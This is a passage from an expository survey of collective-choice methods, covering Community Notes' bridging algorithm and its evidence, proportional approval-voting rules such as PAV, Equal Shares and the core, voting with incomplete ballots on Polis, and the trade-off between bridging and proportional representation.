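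That one dimension mostly separates left from right. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with independent data on ideology in 13 countries, and found that the algorithm captures the main political divide. They attribute the weak coverage of polarizing content to the design. This explanation is consistent with Andreou and Sirivianos's finding that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

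Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether one dimension is enough by fitting the model with different numbers of dimensions and measuring its prediction error on withheld ratings. The error was 0.377 with no viewpoint term, 0.309 with one dimension, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two dimensions gave no improvement over none, so the gain is not just due to the model's added flexibility.

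The second dimension also reflects more than topic. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on both subjects. The second dimension improved these predictions even more than the first did. They interpret it as trust in institutions, but they have no direct measure of trust and could not show that the same dimension carried over between topics. Part of it may also reflect region or language.

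Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding this dimension to the model would not by itself get the more divisive notes published, because their intercepts are low with or without it. It would show that the intercepts are low because people at one end of the second dimension like these notes and people at the other end don't. A designer would then have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or either one, which is looser.

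### Agreement and accuracy

Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to inform readers and a broad range of people to find them helpful, and they tested these goals separately. To test whether notes informed readers, they showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without a note and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, with 7,387 respondents, notes chosen by matrix factorization reduced agreement by 41%, while notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced it by 22%. In a later survey of 15,935 users, notes chosen by matrix factorization reduced agreement by 26%.

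These results show that the notes persuade people, which is valuable only if the notes are accurate. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had not won enough agreement to appear. Wojcik and colleagues chose this trade-off because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

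In a theoretical analysis, *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) assumed that each rater's private opinion of a note is the sum of the model's four terms and random error. If everyone reports that opinion honestly and the average viewpoint is known, the estimated i_n approaches its true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people instead shift their ratings toward the outcome they expect, the estimate is wrong for at least some notes, no matter how much data there is.

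Since September 2022, raters have had to agree with the eventual outcomes often enough to earn the right to write notes, which gives them an incentive to shade their ratings toward the outcome they expect. After this change, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and the model's viewpoint term dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. Both declines could reflect conformity, but X also relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

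Even in the favorable half of the theory, the "true" i_n in the proof is how helpful people perceive a note to be, apart from their viewpoints, and not how accurate the note is. If raters of all viewpoints share a mistaken belief, a note that repeats it will have a high true i_n. The viewpoint term can remove only errors on which the two sides differ.

Coordinated manipulation can also make agreement a poor guide to accuracy. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that among notes with below-median scores and at least 10 ratings, fewer than 10 coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes over the threshold. They studied the core model without X's other protections and have since added defenses against this kind of attack. Laprevotte cites simulations by other researchers in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

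### Evidence or preference

A high i_n can be read as evidence that a note is accurate or useful, or as a measure of what people with different viewpoints jointly prefer. Most of the results above concern the first reading, and the reasons bridging works there don't apply to the second.

When the question is factual, raters are like witnesses. If left-biased and right-biased raters both rate a note helpful, its accuracy explains their agreement better than either bias does. Subtracting the part of each rating that viewpoint predicts makes sense because that part is mostly error. Ignoring head counts also makes sense, because a hundred raters with the same bias provide little more evidence than ten.

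One statement in the Seattle conversation on Polis was that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. If support for it varies with political viewpoint, that variation reflects a large part of what the participants want and isn't an error to remove. We can infer from a low intercept that people disagree about the statement, but not that its supporters are mistaken or that the smaller side deserves as much influence as the larger.

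The treatment of individual raters is also easier to justify if ratings are evidence than if they are votes. The 2022 algorithm excluded people whose ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and its filters together removed about half of the raters. This is a reasonable way to screen out unreliable witnesses, but in a vote it would disenfranchise people for being on the losing side. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings. That may do little harm if those people are good at spotting errors, but it is hard to defend if the aim is to find out what a population wants.

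Doctors can also test the algorithm by checking the vaccine notes it selects against medical evidence, but there is no such check for preferences. The closest equivalent in the Birdwatch research is the test of the second goal. In the later survey, 64% of respondents found the selected notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. In the earlier survey, matrix factorization had raised perceived helpfulness over the baseline methods by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. These results are evidence of broader appeal, but respondents were judging whether a note helped them understand a tweet, and people can agree on that while wanting different things from a wage law or an AI system.

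## Proportional representation: giving each group its share of a list

Proportional rules assess the list as a whole and take into account how many people are in each group, whereas the bridging scores that platforms use rate statements one at a time and ignore how many people are on each side. When *n* people choose *k* statements, each place on the list corresponds to *n/k* people, so any *n/k* people who agree on a statement can claim a place. For example, if 100 people choose five statements, any 20 who agree on a statement can claim one of the five places.

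### Claims to one place or several

In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into two requirements. A slate satisfies the weaker one, justified representation (JR), if every set of at least *n/k* people who all approve the same statement includes at least one person who approves a statement on the slate.

In the earlier example of 60 people in camp A and 40 in camp B, the bridging scores selected the five c-statements. That slate fails JR because 30 people in camp A approve none of the c-statements but all approve the a-statements, and 20 people are enough for a claim. The 20 people in camp B who approve no c-statement also have a claim, as they exactly meet that minimum. The five a-statements, which win on raw approval, fail as well, because the 40 people in camp B approve none of them.

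JR is easy to satisfy because a group has no further claim once one member approves one statement on the slate. A slate of one a-statement and four b-statements would satisfy it. Extended justified representation (EJR) rules this slate out because it entitles larger groups to more statements. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to *k*, each set of at least ℓ·*n/k* people who all approve at least ℓ of the same statements must include someone who approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. Camp A has 60 people (3 × 20) who all approve the same five statements, so at least one of them must approve at least three statements on the slate. On this slate, each of them approves only one.

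A list of three a-statements and two b-statements satisfies EJR. All 60 people in camp A approve three winners and all 40 in camp B approve two, which is the most that groups of those sizes can claim. People from different camps agree only on c-statements. The 50 people who approve those can claim two places, and each already approves at least two winners.

EJR does not require anyone to define the camps, so there is no clustering step to go wrong. It covers every set of people who are numerous enough and agree on enough, including sets that cut across the camps, and one person can belong to many such sets. Polis would hide the 15 steady dissenters inside a group of 70. Under EJR, in a population of 100, they would have a claim to representation on any slate of seven or more places, provided they agreed on some statement, even if no algorithm had identified them as a group. They would be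 too few to have that claim on a slate of six.

### Proportional approval voting

Thiele's rule, with its weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, is now called proportional approval voting (PAV). If a list has three a items and two b items, each of the 60 people in camp A contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and each of the 40 people in camp B contributes 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The total is 60 × 11/6 + 40 × 3/2 = 110 + 60 = 170.

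| Slate | JR | EJR | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| five c | fails | fails | 114 |
| five a | fails | fails | 137 |
| one a, four b | satisfies | fails | 143 |
| one a, one b, three c | satisfies | satisfies | 154 |
| three a, two b | satisfies | satisfies | 170 |

Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV always satisfies EJR, and that no sequence of weights other than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on guarantees this. To see why these weights work, suppose that 60 of the 100 people all approve the same three statements, but none of them approves more than two statements on the slate. Then at least one of the three must be missing from the slate. Adding it would give each of the 60 people at least another 1/3 of a point, for a total of at least 20 points.

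The slate now has six statements, so one must be removed. Someone who approves *j* of the six loses 1/*j* points if any one of those *j* is removed, so that person's possible losses add up to 1, and everyone's add up to at most 100. The average loss per statement is therefore at most 16.7 points, and removing at least one of the statements loses no more than that. The exchange raises the score by at least 3.3 points, so the original slate did not have the highest score.

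Finding the highest-scoring slate can take too long when there are many statements. Thiele also proposed a faster method that adds statements one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most points. This method, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s, can violate even JR. Another fast method starts with any slate and keeps swapping statements until no swap adds enough points. It preserves the EJR guarantee.

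### The Method of Equal Shares

*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019) takes a different approach, now known as the Method of Equal Shares, in which people buy statements with equal amounts of virtual money. In the example, everyone starts with 1 unit and each statement costs *n/k* = 20 units. Only the people who approve a statement pay for it, and they split the cost equally. If someone can't afford an equal share, they pay whatever they have left and the others make up the difference. At each step, the method adds the statement whose largest individual payment is smallest.

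| Step | Largest payment for an a | For a c | For a b | Added | Money left per person in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | a | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | a | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | a | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | too expensive | 1.00 | 0.50 | b | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | too expensive | too expensive | 0.50 | b | 0 | 0 |

At step 3, a c-statement becomes more expensive for its supporters in camp B, because its 30 supporters in camp A can contribute only 10 units in total. After that step, camp A has no units left, and camp B can buy two statements of its own. The result is again three a-statements and two b-statements.

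The budgets also explain why the method satisfies EJR. Sixty people who all approve the same three statements can buy any of them for at most 1/3 each. As long as each person has bought no more than two statements, at 1/3 or less apiece, everyone has at least 1/3 left and the group can afford another. The method therefore cannot stop, or charge any of them more than 1/3 for a statement, until someone in the group has bought three. However, it can run out of affordable statements before the slate is full, and then it needs a second rule to fill the remaining places.

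Cities have used Equal Shares to allocate money to local projects. Peters lists Wieliczka in Poland, Aarau in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands among the places where residents voted and the method determined which projects were funded.

### Groups that agree only in part

EJR gives a group several places only if its members all approve several of the same statements. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, discuss the objection that real ballots seldom overlap this much, so few groups qualify and EJR requires little. In the example, sixty people who have only one approved statement in common could claim only one place, however many other statements smaller groups among them agree on.

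A stricter version, EJR+, also protects groups that agree on only one statement. If at least ℓ·*n/k* people approve a statement that isn't on the slate, at least one of them must approve ℓ statements that are. So if the 60 people's shared statement is left off, at least one of them must approve three winners. PAV and Equal Shares both satisfy EJR+. EJR+ is also much easier to check than EJR, so anyone with the table of votes could audit a published slate.

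The *core* goes further and also covers groups whose members have no approved statement in common. A group is large enough to claim a list T if it has at least |T|·*n/k* members. A slate is in the core if no group can claim a list in which every member approves more statements than in the slate.

Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) show in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that PAV can fail this test, using an example with four people and eight places. Persons 1 and 2 both approve statements 1 and 2. Person 1 also approves statement 3, and person 2 also approves statement 4. One of the slates that tie for the highest PAV score contains statements 1 and 2 and six statements that only persons 3 and 4 support. Persons 1 and 2 are half the voters, so they can claim four places. If they filled those places with statements 1 to 4, each would have three approved statements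 instead of two. EJR cannot help them get four places, because they have only two approved statements in common.

Whether every election has a slate in the core was the field's central open question. Becker and colleagues proved in September 2026 that it does, with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean, and they also gave a fast algorithm for finding one. They too give each person a budget of 1, and look for a slate and a set of payments that meet four conditions:

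- People pay only for statements on the slate that they approve.
- Everyone keeps a reserve at least as large as their biggest payment.
- No statement on the slate collects more than *n/k*.
- The supporters of any statement left off the slate have less than *n/k* in reserve between them.

If such payments exist, no group has a valid objection. Suppose every member of a group prefers list T, keeps their current payments for any winners in T, and adds their full reserve for each new statement in T that they approve. Each member gains more approved statements than they give up, and their reserve is at least as large as any of their payments, so each member's total is at least 1. But no statement in T can receive more than *n/k*, and the new ones receive less. The group therefore has fewer than |T|·*n/k* members, too few to claim T.

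For a slate of three a-statements and two b-statements, an even split of each person's budget works. Each person in camp A pays 1/4 for each of the three a-statements and keeps 1/4, while each person in camp B pays 1/3 for each of the two b-statements and keeps 1/3. Each a-statement receives 15 in total and each b-statement 13.3, both under the limit of 20. Supporters of an a-statement omitted from the slate have 15 left in total, supporters of an omitted b-statement 13.3, and supporters of an omitted c-statement 14.2. The slate is therefore in the core.

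PAV amounts to always using this even split. In the four-person example, persons 1 and 2 would each pay 1/3 for statement 1, for a total of 2/3, which exceeds the limit of 1/2. Becker and colleagues' new rule keeps payments as even as possible without exceeding the limit.

### One statement for each person

Under EJR and the core, how well a person is represented depends on how many winners they approve. This makes sense for a list of principles that all apply to an AI at once, but less so for a summary of public opinion in which each statement expresses a complete viewpoint. In such a summary, a person needs only one statement that captures their view.

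*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed balanced justified representation (balanced JR). A slate satisfies it if everyone can be assigned to one of its statements, with equal numbers per statement apart from rounding, so that no group has a valid complaint. With approval votes, a group of at least *n/k* people has a valid complaint if they all approve the same statement but none of them approves the one they were assigned. In the general version, which uses ratings instead of approvals, a group of that size can complain if all its members would rate the same statement at or above a given level and all rate their assigned statements below it.

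Assigning an equal number of people to each statement rules out a slate of one a-statement and four b-statements. Only 20 people can be assigned to the a-statement, so 40 people in camp A must be assigned to b-statements they don't approve, even though all 40 approve every a-statement. Without equal numbers, all 60 could be assigned to the single a-statement and nobody could complain. With three a-statements and two b-statements, everyone can be assigned to a statement they approve. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper that also lets statements take up different amounts of space, gives the same reason for balance. Without balance, a slate could devote equal space to a common opinion and its much rarer opposite.

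Balanced JR can also conflict with EJR. In an example from Fish and colleagues, two people choose a slate of two statements. Each person has a specific statement worth 3 points to them and 0 to the other, and two vaguer statements are worth 2 points to both. The specific pair fails the graded version of EJR, which adds up each person's points, because it gives each person only 3 points while the vague pair gives each 4. Only the specific pair satisfies balanced JR, and it describes each person better. Even with simple approval votes, a slate can satisfy balanced JR and fail EJR, or be in the core and fail balanced JR.

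### What a group's claim does not cover

All of these requirements leave room for large inequalities within a group. Take the slate of one a, one b and three c. It satisfies EJR and balanced JR and is even in the core. But 30 people in camp A approve four winners and the other 30 approve one, and the split in camp B is the same, with 20 people on each side. Camp A's claim to three places is met because *someone* in it approves at least three. (This leeway also leaves room for bridging statements on a proportional slate.)

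A guarantee for every member would be better, but sometimes no slate can provide it. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 people and three places. Four statements have four supporters each, so each group of supporters is large enough to claim a place, but whichever statement is left out, at least one of its supporters approves none of the winners. In the paper's experiments, however, some slate often gave every member of every such group at least one winner they approved. PAV also guarantees that if ℓ·*n/k* people approve a statement it leaves out, they approve more than ℓ − 1 winners on average.

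Groups just below the threshold have no claim to a place. In an example from *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020), 66 of 100 voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. With three places to fill, a group needs 33.3 people to claim one. Electing a, b and c satisfies EJR even though 34 people get no candidate they approve, because d's 33 supporters are too few. PAV would elect a, b and d. EJR is a minimum standard, so the choice of rule still matters. A lower threshold would also give d's supporters a claim. Becker and colleagues show that slates in the core still exist when any group larger than *n*/(*k* + 1), here 25 people, can claim one place.

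A group's claim also depends on which statements are available. If 30 people share a worry about an AI system but nobody submits a statement they can all approve, or a moderator removes the only one, they have no common statement on which to base a claim. Fish and colleagues address this by extending balanced JR to every statement that anyone could write, which requires a language model to write the missing ones.

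Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Lackner and Skowron point out that approval ballots don't let voters say that two candidates should not both win. If the five a-statements are all rewordings of "AI should be respectful", camp A can receive three places and still get only one principle. Organizers can remove duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did. Repetition matters less in a summary of opinion, and Fish and colleagues allow the same statement to fill several places to show how many people hold a view.

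However, a group cannot increase its share by flooding the platform with rewordings of the same statements. The rewordings let its members use their full entitlement but give them no extra votes or virtual money. Averaging over every divide in the conversation, as Blair and colleagues propose for bridging, is more vulnerable to such flooding.

Finally, none of these rules accounts for opposition. Lackner and Skowron note that a missing approval can mean either indifference or strong objection. PAV and Equal Shares would select the two b-statements on the slate whether camp A didn't care about them or found them intolerable.

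### When people vote on few statements

So far, we have assumed that everyone votes on everything. But in the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing on Polis, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 comments, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

Polis displays a list of the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only comments from the first set will appear on the list, so nearly half of the participants may find nothing they support. Polis also tries to represent each opinion group with comments that distinguish it from the others, but this method has no formal guarantee of representation, and its results depend on how Polis clusters the participants.

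The problem can continue a long way down a ranking. In an example from *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016), 50% of people approve the first 100 of 300 options, another 30% approve the next 100, and the remaining 20% approve the last 100. Ranking by raw approval leaves half the population with nothing in the top 100. Because readers stop at different places, Skowron and colleagues instead want each group to have its share of the list down to any point. If a quarter of voters agree on three options, about one of those options should be in the top four, two in the top eight and three in the top twelve, though exact shares are not always possible.

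To choose a proportional slate, organizers must know which comments have the same supporters, as well as each comment's approval rate. Halpern and colleagues give an example with a two-comment slate. Half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve comments 2 and 3. All three comments have 50% approval, but a slate of 2 and 3 includes nothing that half the participants approve. To see which comments share supporters, organizers need people who have voted on at least two of the three. If there are 1,000 comments and each person votes on two, only three of the 499,500 possible pairs are informative, and organizers don't know in advance which three.

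Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding beforehand who will vote on which comments is impractical even for JR. For some slate lengths, the number of ballots needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments would take about 2,000 times as many ballots.

They solve this by choosing which comments to show people as the votes come in. The algorithm starts with any slate and shows each new participant the current slate along with a few other comments. From the answers, it estimates how many PAV points each comment would add. It then swaps in the most valuable one and repeats this with new participants. A comment that only 20% of people like can be valuable if those people like nothing on the slate yet, whereas Polis's own formula prioritizes comments with many agree votes.

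This greatly reduces the number of participants needed, but with 200 comments, five places and 20 votes per person, the formula from the proof still requires more than four billion participants to guarantee EJR with 95% probability. Even if groups had to be twice as large to have a claim, it would require about 13 million.

Real conversations are easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants each. They simulated 20 votes per person and chose slates of five, seven and ten comments. They scored each slate so that a score of at least 1 guarantees EJR, though a lower score doesn't prove a violation. The improved version's slates scored at least 1 in 83% of cases and never below 0.75, a level at which EJR's guarantee still holds for groups a third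 larger than usual. Slates chosen by raw approval scored below 1 in 38% of cases, sometimes far below, even though that method used everyone's votes on every comment.

These figures have two limitations. Halpern and colleagues removed comments with more than 60% approval because keeping them would have made EJR trivial to satisfy, so raw approval would probably do better on a complete conversation. They also had to predict missing votes to simulate the participants, so the simulated participants may be more predictable than real people.

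They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for politics in general and one for conservatives, and selected ten comments out of 2,135. When the ten were chosen by raw approval, about 25% of the 608 voters approved at most one of them. With a proportional slate based on the complete votes, fewer than 10% did, but the share who approved seven or more also fell, from about 60% to 40%. The improved algorithm, which used only 20 votes per person, came close to the proportional result.

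This method requires a platform to let the algorithm choose at least some of the comments each participant sees. Comments that arrive late may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. A platform could instead predict the missing votes and run PAV on the completed table, but they think this is unlikely to provide the same kind of guarantee.

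## How far the two objectives conflict

In the 60/40 example, the bridging slate (five c-statements) and the proportional slate (three a-statements and two b-statements) are extremes, and a mixed slate can serve both objectives well. To quantify the trade-off between the two objectives, we need a measure of bridging that assesses a whole slate, as JR and EJR do for proportional representation.

### Counting connected pairs

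Dong and colleagues define two such measures. PAIRS counts the pairs of people who have at least one approved winner in common. CONS also counts pairs linked through other people. If persons 1 and 2 both approve one winner, and persons 2 and 3 both approve another, CONS counts persons 1 and 3 as a pair even if they have no approved winner in common. Neither measure requires anyone to name or find groups.

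The 100 people in the example form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,770 are within camp A, 780 within camp B and 2,400 across the camps. An a-statement connects every pair in camp A, and a b-statement connects every pair in camp B. A c-statement connects its 50 supporters, who form 1,225 pairs, 600 of them across the camps. Remesh's score for a statement is the lower of the two camps' approval rates, and the last column of the table is the sum of this score over the five winners.

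| Slate | PAIRS | Pairs across camps | CONS | EJR | Total of Remesh scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five a | 1,770 | 0 | 1,770 | fails | 0 |
| five c | 1,225 | 600 | 1,225 | fails | 2.5 |
| three a, two b | 2,550 | 0 | 2,550 | satisfies | 0 |
| one a, one b, three c | 3,150 | 600 | 4,950 | satisfies | 1.5 |
| three a, one b, one c | 3,150 | 600 | 4,950 | satisfies | 0.5 |

The slate of five c-statements has the highest total of statement scores but the lowest PAIRS. One reason is that all five statements connect the same 50 people, so the last four add nothing to PAIRS, while each one adds to the total of Remesh's scores. The other reason is that PAIRS counts a connection inside a camp as much as one between camps, and more than half of all pairs are inside a camp. As a result, a slate of three a-statements and two b-statements has a much higher PAIRS than five c-statements, even though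 it has no support across the divide. A high PAIRS is therefore not by itself evidence of bridging in the ordinary sense. Counting only the pairs that cross the divide would solve this problem, but someone would then have to decide where the divide is.

Both mixed slates reach the highest possible value of both measures. The slate of three a, one b and one c also satisfies EJR. Camp A can claim three places, and everyone in it approves at least three winners. Camp B can claim two, and 20 of its members approve both the b-statement and the c-statement. The other 20 approve only one winner, whereas they approved two on the slate of three a and two b, so including the bridging statement leaves them worse off without violating EJR. Organizers could replace one of the a-statements instead. That slate would also satisfy EJR, and the loss would fall on 30 people in camp A.

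In this slate, the c-statement counts toward camp B's claim although it expresses nothing particular to camp B. Whether that is enough depends on what people want from representation. Chingoma and colleagues propose a requirement called Distinctive Representation, which is meant to capture a group's unique and defining opinions. Statements that both sides support would presumably do little to meet it, so bridging probably conflicts more with Distinctive Representation than with EJR.

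CONS is also very easy to satisfy. Suppose only one person in each camp approved the c-statement. The slate of three a, one b and one c would then have a PAIRS of 2,551, just one more than with no bridge, but its CONS would still be 4,950, since everyone could be linked through those two people. It would even satisfy EJR, because one person in camp B would approve two winners. A statement that everyone approves connects every pair by itself, so neither PAIRS nor CONS can then distinguish good choices from bad ones for the remaining places. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that refined versions could take the strength of connections into account.

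Sometimes a slate can bridge groups without reducing the number of winners anyone approves. In an example from the same paper, four people choose four statements. On one slate, persons 1 and 3 approve two of the winners and persons 2 and 4 approve the other two, which splits the population in half. On another slate, each winner is approved by a different pair of people, and the pairs overlap so that everyone is linked. Each person approves exactly two winners on either slate. The two slates tie under Thiele's rule, Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares, and a designer could use CONS to break the tie.

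### What no rule can guarantee

Ties like this one are lucky. Dong and colleagues also ask how much of each objective a rule can guarantee in every election. A rule guarantees a fraction α of PAIRS if its slate always connects at least α times as many pairs as the best slate of the same length. A slate either satisfies EJR or doesn't, so they relax EJR by raising the group sizes it requires. A rule guarantees a fraction β of EJR if every group has its usual claim once it is 1/β times the size EJR normally requires. At β = 1/2, with 100 people and five places, a group would need 40 people instead of 20 to claim one place.

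Any rule provably has α + β ≤ 1. A rule that always fully satisfies EJR therefore can't guarantee any positive fraction of the maximum PAIRS, and one that always maximizes PAIRS can't guarantee any positive fraction of EJR.

A simple method reaches this limit by dividing the slate. Suppose there are ten places, and five are for each objective.

If the best possible ten-statement slate for PAIRS is built one statement at a time, the five statements that add the most new connected pairs account for at least half of the total. Those five alone would connect at least half as many pairs as the full slate, because a statement never adds fewer new pairs when others are removed from the slate.

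For EJR, Equal Shares can give each person half a unit of virtual money instead of a whole one. The population can then afford at most five statements. A group twice the usual size has as much money as a group of the usual size had before, so the argument that it can buy its share still holds.

To show that no rule can do better, Dong and colleagues construct elections in which the two objectives need entirely different statements. In one such election, 91,001 people choose 10,001 statements, so any 10 people who agree on a statement can claim a place. The population includes 8,000 circles of 10 people, and each circle has one statement that only its members approve. The rest are a hub of 1,000 people and 10,001 individuals. Each individual approves one statement, which the whole hub also approves.

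A circle's statement connects 45 pairs. Each hub statement connects one more individual to all 1,000 hub members, and the first also connects the hub members to each other. A slate of only hub statements connects 10,500,500 pairs, which is the maximum. But every circle has a valid claim, so the slate must include all 8,000 circle statements, which leaves room for only 2,001 hub statements. The total falls to 2,860,500 pairs, or 27% of the maximum. In larger elections of the same kind, the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. JR is enough to cause this, since each circle claims only one place.

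The example works because a group can be large enough to claim a place and still contain very few pairs. This is less of a problem on a short slate, because any group that can claim one of five places contains at least a fifth of the population, and so a fair number of pairs. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every case, but it gives little indication of how severe the conflict will be for a list of five or ten statements.

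Dong and colleagues prove the same bound when PAIRS is combined with total approval or coverage instead of proportionality. Coverage is the number of people who approve at least one winner. They found the coverage result surprising because PAIRS is also a kind of coverage, but counts pairs instead of people.

The bound is stricter for CONS than for PAIRS. If a rule guarantees a fraction α² of CONS and β of EJR, then α + β ≤ 1. A rule that guarantees half of EJR can therefore guarantee at most a quarter of CONS, compared with half of PAIRS. A long chain of statements, each linking two neighbors, shows where the square comes from. Half of the chain connects only half of the people, who form about a quarter of the pairs.

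Dividing the slate no longer gives a general guarantee, because a few links taken from a chain may connect almost nobody. But Dong and colleagues show that a quarter of CONS and half of EJR can always be achieved together if people can be arranged in a line so that each statement's supporters are next to one another. Opinions on a simple left-right issue might fit this pattern. The exact limit for other populations is unknown.

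### What real elections allow

Worst cases may be rare in practice. In *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting*, Neoh, Chooi and colleagues (2026) looked for the conflict in elections where residents voted on local projects and the city funded a set of them within a budget. They used the 338 of 835 elections in the public library Pabulib that had at most 13 projects and 10,000 voters. With so few projects, they could score every affordable set, 216,585 in all, and check whether any was best on two measures at once.

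| Measures | Elections where one set of projects is best on both | Equal Shares finds such a set | Thiele's one-at-a-time method finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRS and total approval | 222 (65.7%) | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| PAIRS and coverage | 244 (72.2%) | 45.3% | 57.4% |
| CONS and total approval | 203 (60.1%) | 48.8% | 45.9% |
| CONS and coverage | 338 (100%) | 51.5% | 59.5% |

In most of the 338 elections, bridging and the other measure could both be maximized at once. The standard rules often missed this joint optimum, though perhaps not by much. A greedy method for maximizing coverage fell short of the best CONS in 99 elections, but in the median case it still achieved 94.6% of it.

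The perfect score for CONS and coverage is weak evidence about bridging between opposed groups, because CONS added almost no information to coverage in these elections. Only people who approve at least one funded project can be part of a connected pair, so coverage sets an upper limit on CONS. If a single voter approves all of the funded projects, that voter links everyone else who is covered, and CONS reaches the limit. In the median election, 97.2% of the possible outcomes had such a voter. The 60/40 example showed the same weakness, since two people were enough to connect the camps. In 99.4% of outcomes, CONS as a share of its maximum was within 0.01 of the square of coverage as a share of its maximum.

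The study did not establish that bridging is also usually compatible with proportionality. Total approval and coverage do not measure proportionality. In the 60/40 example, choosing five a-statements maximizes total approval but gives camp B nothing. For EJR, Neoh and colleagues used only an approximate check. Some set of projects that maximized PAIRS passed it in 38.5% of elections, and some set that maximized CONS passed it in 39.1%.

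This check can report a violation where there is none. EJR compares what voters received with the cost of actual sets of projects, whereas the check also tests amounts in between. Suppose two voters share a budget of 10. The first approves projects costing 2 and 6, the second approves one costing 7, and the city funds the projects costing 2 and 7. Each voter's share of the budget is 5, so the first voter cannot claim the project that costs 6, and EJR holds. But the check also tests an amount of 3, and it reports a shortfall because the first voter received only 2 and approves a project costing more than 3. Even Equal Shares, which is designed for proportionality, passed in only 32.2% of elections, so low pass rates don't prove that the two objectives conflict. Passing the check doesn't prove that an outcome satisfies EJR either.

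A proper test would be hard to compute. Neoh and colleagues prove that deciding whether an election allows given levels of bridging and EJR together belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Their proof relies on projects having different costs, and it is not yet known whether the problem is as hard for statements, which each take up one place. More generally, *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how proportionality affects which committees and candidates can win in practice.

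### Adding representation to a bridging score

There is better evidence for the weaker requirement, JR. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied platforms that highlight *k* comments from a discussion. Such a platform can score comments in any way, including by bridging, and then choose the slate with the highest total score among those that satisfy JR. They call the resulting loss the price of JR, defined as the highest total without the requirement divided by the highest total with it. A price of 1 means that JR does not lower the total score.

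One of the paper's examples shows why requiring JR can matter. Twelve people in two groups of six choose three comments out of five. Everyone in the first group approves comment 1, and everyone in the second approves comment 2. Only two people, one from each group, approve comments 3, 4 and 5. Remesh's score gives 0 to comments 1 and 2, because each is rejected by one of the groups, and 1/6 to each of the other three. The bridging slate therefore consists of comments 3, 4 and 5, and ten of the twelve people approve nothing on it. JR requires comments 1 and 2, which leaves room for only one of the bridging comments and cuts the slate's total score by a factor of 3, from 1/2 to 1/6.

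That is the highest possible price for three places. Revel and colleagues prove that the price never exceeds *k*, the number of places, for any score that is zero when nobody approves a comment. For a score based only on a comment's text, such as a civility rating, the price has no upper limit, because the ratings may be unrelated to what people approve.

The limit is much lower if the population divides into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve. With γ such groups, the price is at most *k*/(*k* − γ). The platform can include one such comment for each group, so that everyone approves something on the slate, and fill the remaining places by score. In the 60/40 example, the limit is 5/(5 − 2), or about 1.67, and the actual price equals it. JR requires at least one a-statement and one b-statement, so the best total of Remesh scores falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The resulting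 slate of one a, one b and three c also satisfies EJR, so the stronger requirement doesn't lower the total any further in this case.

To estimate how far the objectives conflict in practice, Revel and colleagues used discussions on Remesh about campus protests and the right to assemble. The discussions covered ten questions, each with 105 to 310 participants and about as many comments. For each question, they chose eight comments using each of three scores. The first was the number of approvals. The second was the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third was the average rating from Perspective API, a set of text classifiers, across seven qualities such as nuance, curiosity and respect.

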